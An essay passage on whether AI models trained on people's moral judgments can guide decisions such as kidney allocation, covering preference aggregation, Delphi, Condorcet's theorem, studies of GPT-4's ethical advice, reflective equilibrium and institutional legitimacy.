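Training a separate model for each person avoids imposing other people's views on her, but it requires many answers from her. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. Collecting that many answers is feasible with a few dozen committed people but hardly with a million. Nor can more answers remove the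 instability that Boerstler and colleagues found in people's own choices.

Separate models still need a rule for combining them when only one decision is possible. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of rules with an adjustable concern for inequality. If *n* people give an option positive scores u₁ to uₙ, its overall value is

((u₁^(1−k) + … + uₙ^(1−k)) / n)^(1/(1−k)).

When k is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. At k = 1 the formula breaks down, so the rule uses the geometric mean instead. As k grows, the value approaches the lowest score. Suppose three people score one policy 9, 9 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first policy has the higher average (6.3 against 5), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 1). All these rules assume that a score of 9 means the same for everyone, and people's choices alone do not establish that.

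Rules that take account of inequality also need more information about each person. Linear social choice studies how to combine the preferences of people who each score options by a weighted sum of features. Flanigan and Si place Noothigattu and colleagues' method within linear social choice. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Ge and co-authors show that sparse pairwise comparisons cannot reveal some of the facts about a population that rules that take account of inequality need.

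In an invented example of how this can happen, two populations are each split into two equal halves, and a policy offers one unit of each of two features.

| | Weights of one half | Weights of the other half | Their scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 2 and −2 |
| Second population | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

If each person answers only one question, both populations split 50 to 50 on every possible question, because the two halves of each population always have equally strong preferences in opposite directions. The answers therefore look the same, even though the policy sharply divides the first population and leaves everyone in the second indifferent. Two answers per person would start to reveal the difference, because people in the first population who want more of one feature also tend to want more of the other, while those in the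 second tend to want less of it.

### Giving several answers

A language model that answers in sentences can give more than one verdict. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer. The term comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is some but not conclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

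Someone has to decide where that range ends. If it is too wide, a fringe view appears to have the same standing as a common one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, but Sorensen and colleagues note that language models struggle with this. People also tend to prefer assertive answers, so training on their ratings may discourage a model from presenting several views. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a suggestion that ordinary training is compatible with this kind of pluralism, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

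One earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give several perspectives directly. On health questions, *VITAL* found that simply prompting a model covered the range of views better than Modular Pluralism did.

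Sorensen and colleagues also describe steerable models, which answer from whatever perspective the user specifies. A user could ask how the kidney choice looks to someone who cares only about dependents. If the perspective is as broad as "a conservative", the answer may be a stereotype. Even an accurate answer may not be based on the values the user specified. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies whether models follow organisations' policies, reports that in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the intended one.

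A list of reasonable answers could include both Ruth's view that heavy drinkers have a weaker claim to a kidney and the views of people who reject it, but a hospital with one kidney would still have to choose a patient.

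## From what people believe to what is right

Suppose the hospital had a predictor that was never wrong about anyone's settled view of which of two patients should get a kidney. The hospital could use it to find out what everyone in the community thinks about the choice. To conclude from those views who ought to get the kidney, it would need a further premise that connects what people believe with what is right.

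Kilov and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger. We can expose that mistake by multiplying 8 by a half. Ethics has no similar check that everyone accepts, so anyone who wants to use predictions as a guide to what is right has to argue for a premise connecting the two. That premise could be that widely shared beliefs are usually correct, that beliefs which survive careful reflection are usually correct, or that a public institution should follow the public's views even where they are mistaken.

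### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi responds to "killing a bear to please a child" with "it's wrong", rather than reporting that most American annotators would call it wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that this makes it a normative system, one that prescribes conduct, even though its designers call it descriptive. They accept that a representative collection of judgments might help researchers describe a population's ethical views, if it held up against surveys, ethnographies and experiments. But they argue that because a moral judgment ranks some states of the world above others, a model that generates such judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". They also object to treating the diversity of Delphi's training data as a strength, because conflicting views belong in a description of public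 opinion but would make a guide to conduct contradict itself.

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's judgments and does not prescribe a "moral truth". They released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it, and they write that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever give moral advice.

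This seems right as a defence of prediction. A pollster who reports that most people condemn an act is not condemning it, and Delphi's website could have presented its answers as similar reports. Talat and colleagues overlook the difference between making a moral judgment and reporting one when they hold that providing a moral judgment is normative regardless of context.

But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi in ways that their defence doesn't cover. They used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, which treats its predictions as a standard. Their human rights test also went beyond description, because it compared Delphi's answers with the Universal Declaration rather than with people's recorded judgments.

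### Whether a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of judges answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent of each other. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

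[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. With three judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the sum is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 0.65. The advantage grows quickly with more judges, but so does the disadvantage if they are right less than half the time:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
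|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 2% |

We can't tell from the votes alone which row applies. If 61 of 101 judges call an act wrong, it may be wrong and the judges fairly reliable, or it may be permissible and the judges fairly unreliable. Either case would typically produce about that split.

Independence fails when people share a prejudice. In an invented example, each judge is right 70 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20 percent of the time on the remaining fifth, where a shared prejudice misleads them. Overall, each judge is still right 60 percent of the time. A majority of 101 judges is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if the judges were independent. Adding a million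 more judges would not help.

Machine learning researchers have used Condorcet's theorem to explain how a model can outperform the people who label its training data. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, consider whether this works for morality. They draw a comparison with face recognition, where people disagree about who is in a blurry photograph, but a model trained on clear photographs of the same person can often identify them. Similarly, a model might learn from moral cases that people judge well and then correctly judge cases that divide them.

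Researchers can check a face recognition system against photographs of people they can already identify. They might find that it recognises Barack Obama in a blurry picture but fails to recognise the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd in a sharp one, because the labellers didn't know his face. Without a similar check for moral questions, they can't tell whether a model has answered a hard question correctly or repeated its labellers' mistake. Schuster and Kilov suggest that most people might be wrong to favour saving the young over the old, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth. They don't claim that this preference is mistaken, only that someone can reasonably think so. Such a person has no reason to accept the answer of a model that learned from people who share the preference.

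In a well-known contest, the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Talat and colleagues go further than Schuster and Kilov and call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because moral questions have no single answer that can be verified as the ox's weight can. If moral questions have no correct answers at all, p has no meaning and the theorem does not apply. But Talat and colleagues also call discrimination against Roma people unethical, while noting that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. That judgment is easier to defend if moral questions have correct answers that majorities can get wrong. Schuster and Kilov's objection depends only on the weaker claim that we have no independent way to check whether a moral judgment is correct.

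The labels in a moral dataset may not even be moral judgments. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but hardly a moral verdict. Its output for drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", both for someone pregnant and for a Mormon.

Training on experts' verdicts would avoid relying on the public, but someone has to identify the experts. Schuster and Kilov describe an early program called MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, as ethicists do. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it, but no comparable test shows which of two ethicists is right. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals for "artificial moral experts" assume that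 moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it.

Shared beliefs may still be some evidence of what is right. They are better evidence when people with different upbringings and interests agree, because such people are less likely to share a prejudice. But a model that predicts those beliefs adds no further evidence. If three language models trained on much the same text all label an act wrong, their outputs are not three independent pieces of evidence.

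### When people prefer a model's advice

Even if nobody can check moral advice directly, people may be able to recognise good advice when they read it. Several studies have asked people to compare a model's advice with a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short answers about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a student in an introductory philosophy course had written one answer and GPT-4 had generated the other. Participants chose which answer was better on ten qualities, without knowing where the answers came from.

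For each quality, a participant's score could range from −10, if she chose GPT-4's answer every time, to 10, if she chose the student's every time. The average was −3.0 for intelligence, −2.1 for agreement and −1.2 for virtue, so participants chose GPT-4's answers somewhat more often. The difference in compassion was not significant. The researchers had picked the best answers from a group of 68 students, which makes the result more impressive, but the students were not experts.

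Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch compared GPT-4's advice with an expert's in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026). They took twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer the same letters, using one of his replies as a model of style. In a pilot study with 187 people, those who rated single replies found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, while those who compared two replies chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose GPT-4's 55.5 percent of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be chance. Meincke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and three co-authors, in which people rated GPT-4o's advice above that of a representative sample of Americans and above Appiah's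 on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. PsyPost describes the advantage over Appiah as slight.

The main study had 642 participants in three groups:

| What participants saw | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from the first row to the second is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer, while the second said which reply was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same replies, and naming the sources lowered the model's share by about seven points without changing the advice. *A moral Turing test* likewise reports that people's beliefs about who produced a moral judgment affect whether they agree with it.

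Style can also affect ratings. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' answers averaged 324. Once participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 percent of them identified it more than half the time. Most mentioned word choice and length as clues. A published response to the study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. Meincke and colleagues matched the style more closely, but they acknowledge that their participants may have judged the quality of the writing as well as the advice.

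Even with perfect control for style, ratings of moral advice can't show whether people's moral beliefs are correct, because people rate the advice by those same beliefs. A model that predicted each reader's opinion and repeated it in elegant prose would probably score very well, and slaveholders would rate it just as highly for defending slavery.

Rating replies one at a time also misses faults that appear only across several replies. For example, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to opposite questions. Someone who reads only one of the two answers may find it convincing and never notice the contradiction. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that advice can appear compelling without being sound.

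### What people would believe after reflection

Ordinary verdicts may be hasty or ill-informed, so a more plausible premise is that only beliefs that have survived criticism have authority. Rawls restricted his 1951 procedure to considered judgments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described how a person compares her judgments about cases with general principles. When they conflict, she revises whichever she finds less credible on reflection, and continues until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. In its more demanding form, she also has to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

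This changes what a model has to predict. Suppose Ruth reads about addiction and concludes that many heavy drinkers had much less choice than she thought. She might keep her principle about people who damaged their health by choice but stop applying it to those drinkers. Or she might notice that she would never put an injured skier last in the queue, and give up the principle. Either way, a model that perfectly predicts her present verdicts would mispredict her later ones.

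Most existing data concern present verdicts. Talat and colleagues point out that even a very good model trained on such data could be expected only to reproduce the answers a poll of the same population would have given at the time. Keswani and colleagues' interviews, in which four of twenty people changed their minds, come closer to what is needed, but there are far too few of them to train a model.

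An experiment could record people's verdicts, then give a randomly chosen half of them the relevant facts, the strongest arguments on each side and a list of their own conflicting answers. Everyone would answer again the same day and a month later. Researchers would train a model on some participants' answers and test whether it predicted other participants' revised verdicts better than a program that always predicted no change.

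People may change a verdict without reflecting on it, though. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that users' moral judgments shifted with the chatbot's advice even though that advice was inconsistent. The experiment would therefore need to vary the order of the arguments and who seemed to have written them. If people reached the same view whatever the order or apparent author, and still held it a month later, that would be some evidence that the arguments had changed their minds rather than the presentation.

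The results would still be predictions of belief. Two people can reflect carefully from different starting points and settle on different views, and a slaveholder might make his views consistent without making them any better. Some philosophers think that what is right is simply what suitable reflection would endorse, and on their view a perfect model of reflection would predict what is right. Others can treat reflective agreement as better evidence than a quick survey, because reflection removes some factual errors and inconsistencies, though not a prejudice that is consistent with the person's other beliefs.

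### Getting the answer without understanding it

Even if a model's moral answers were reliably correct and we had good reason to think so, accepting them as we accept a weather forecast could leave us without an understanding of why they were correct. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that someone who accepts on another person's word that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, understanding requires the ability to follow an explanation, give one in your own words and work out the answer in similar cases for yourself.

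Hills thinks this matters because acting well involves more than doing the right thing. A doctor who gives the kidney to the right patient only because a screen displayed the name has not responded to the patient's need. She can't justify the decision to the patient who was passed over, and she won't know what to do when a case differs in a way the model's input leaves out.

Others have replied that relying on moral testimony is often reasonable. Paulina Sliwa points out that people ask friends for moral advice when they suspect their own judgment is biased. A doctor who knows that she favours patients who remind her of her father may do better to defer to someone else, even if she then understands less about why the decision is right. In an emergency, there may be no time to gain that understanding.

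The force of Hills's argument also depends on what the model provides. "It's wrong" gives a person almost nothing to understand, and "82 percent of people would call this wrong" gives her no moral reason. A language model's explanation may give her considerations that she can examine and accept or reject for herself. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict, as long as the considerations are good and she grasps them. But she then accepts the conclusion because of the argument, and her justification no longer depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

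The same is true of a forecast of Ruth's own reflective view. If a model predicts that after a month's thought she would stop counting past drinking, she could adopt that view today, but she would have the conclusion without the reasoning that was supposed to justify it.

### Rules for shared institutions

A hospital can't wait for everyone to agree or understand before it adopts a rule, and the rule may be legitimate even if some people think it is wrong. Schuster and Kilov compare this with an election, where the losers have a political reason to accept the result even if they don't believe the better candidate won. Many researchers who collect moral judgments have this sort of justification in mind. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who work on the kidney models, write that they do not aim to build an AI that can "tell people what is really and truly moral or immoral".

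Legitimacy matters more for a model than for individual decisions because a model applies the same policy everywhere. Human drivers react differently in an emergency, so the risk to pedestrians is partly random. If every driverless car protected its passengers first, pedestrians would bear the extra risk every time.

Schuster and Kilov argue that collecting judgments does not make the resulting policy legitimate. They imagine a public divided over whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list. In a referendum, people can debate a stated policy and know what a vote for it means. Someone who answers survey questions about pairs of patients doesn't know what policy a model will learn from her answers or how each answer will affect it. She can't debate the policy beforehand because it doesn't exist yet, and afterwards it may be too complex for anyone to understand.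 Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority but gives people no chance to debate.

This objection is strong against a large neural network but weaker against a weighted sum of a few features. A hospital could publish a rule that counts one dependent as much as six extra years of life, hold a debate and put the rule to a vote. The survey would help draft the rule, and the vote would make it legitimate. The hospital would also have to decide how the draft should treat minorities, who can have very little influence when people's weights are averaged.

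Someone also has to be accountable for a model's decisions. An annotator can defend her own judgment about a case, but she has no control over what a model later does with it. Talat and colleagues argue that a system like Delphi produces new verdicts from thousands of such judgments and attributes them to a common sense that no individual holds or is accountable for. They consider such systems "unsafe at any accuracy", because better predictions would not make anyone responsible or give the people affected a way to contest the result. They prefer machines with specific safeguards that, like seat belts, don't require moral judgment.

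A hospital could answer much of this objection by making a named committee responsible for the rule and allowing patients to appeal. That would make the rule more legitimate, but not necessarily right. If the community voted to put heavy drinkers last and Ruth's view is mistaken, the hospital would still wrong the patients it turned away under the rule.
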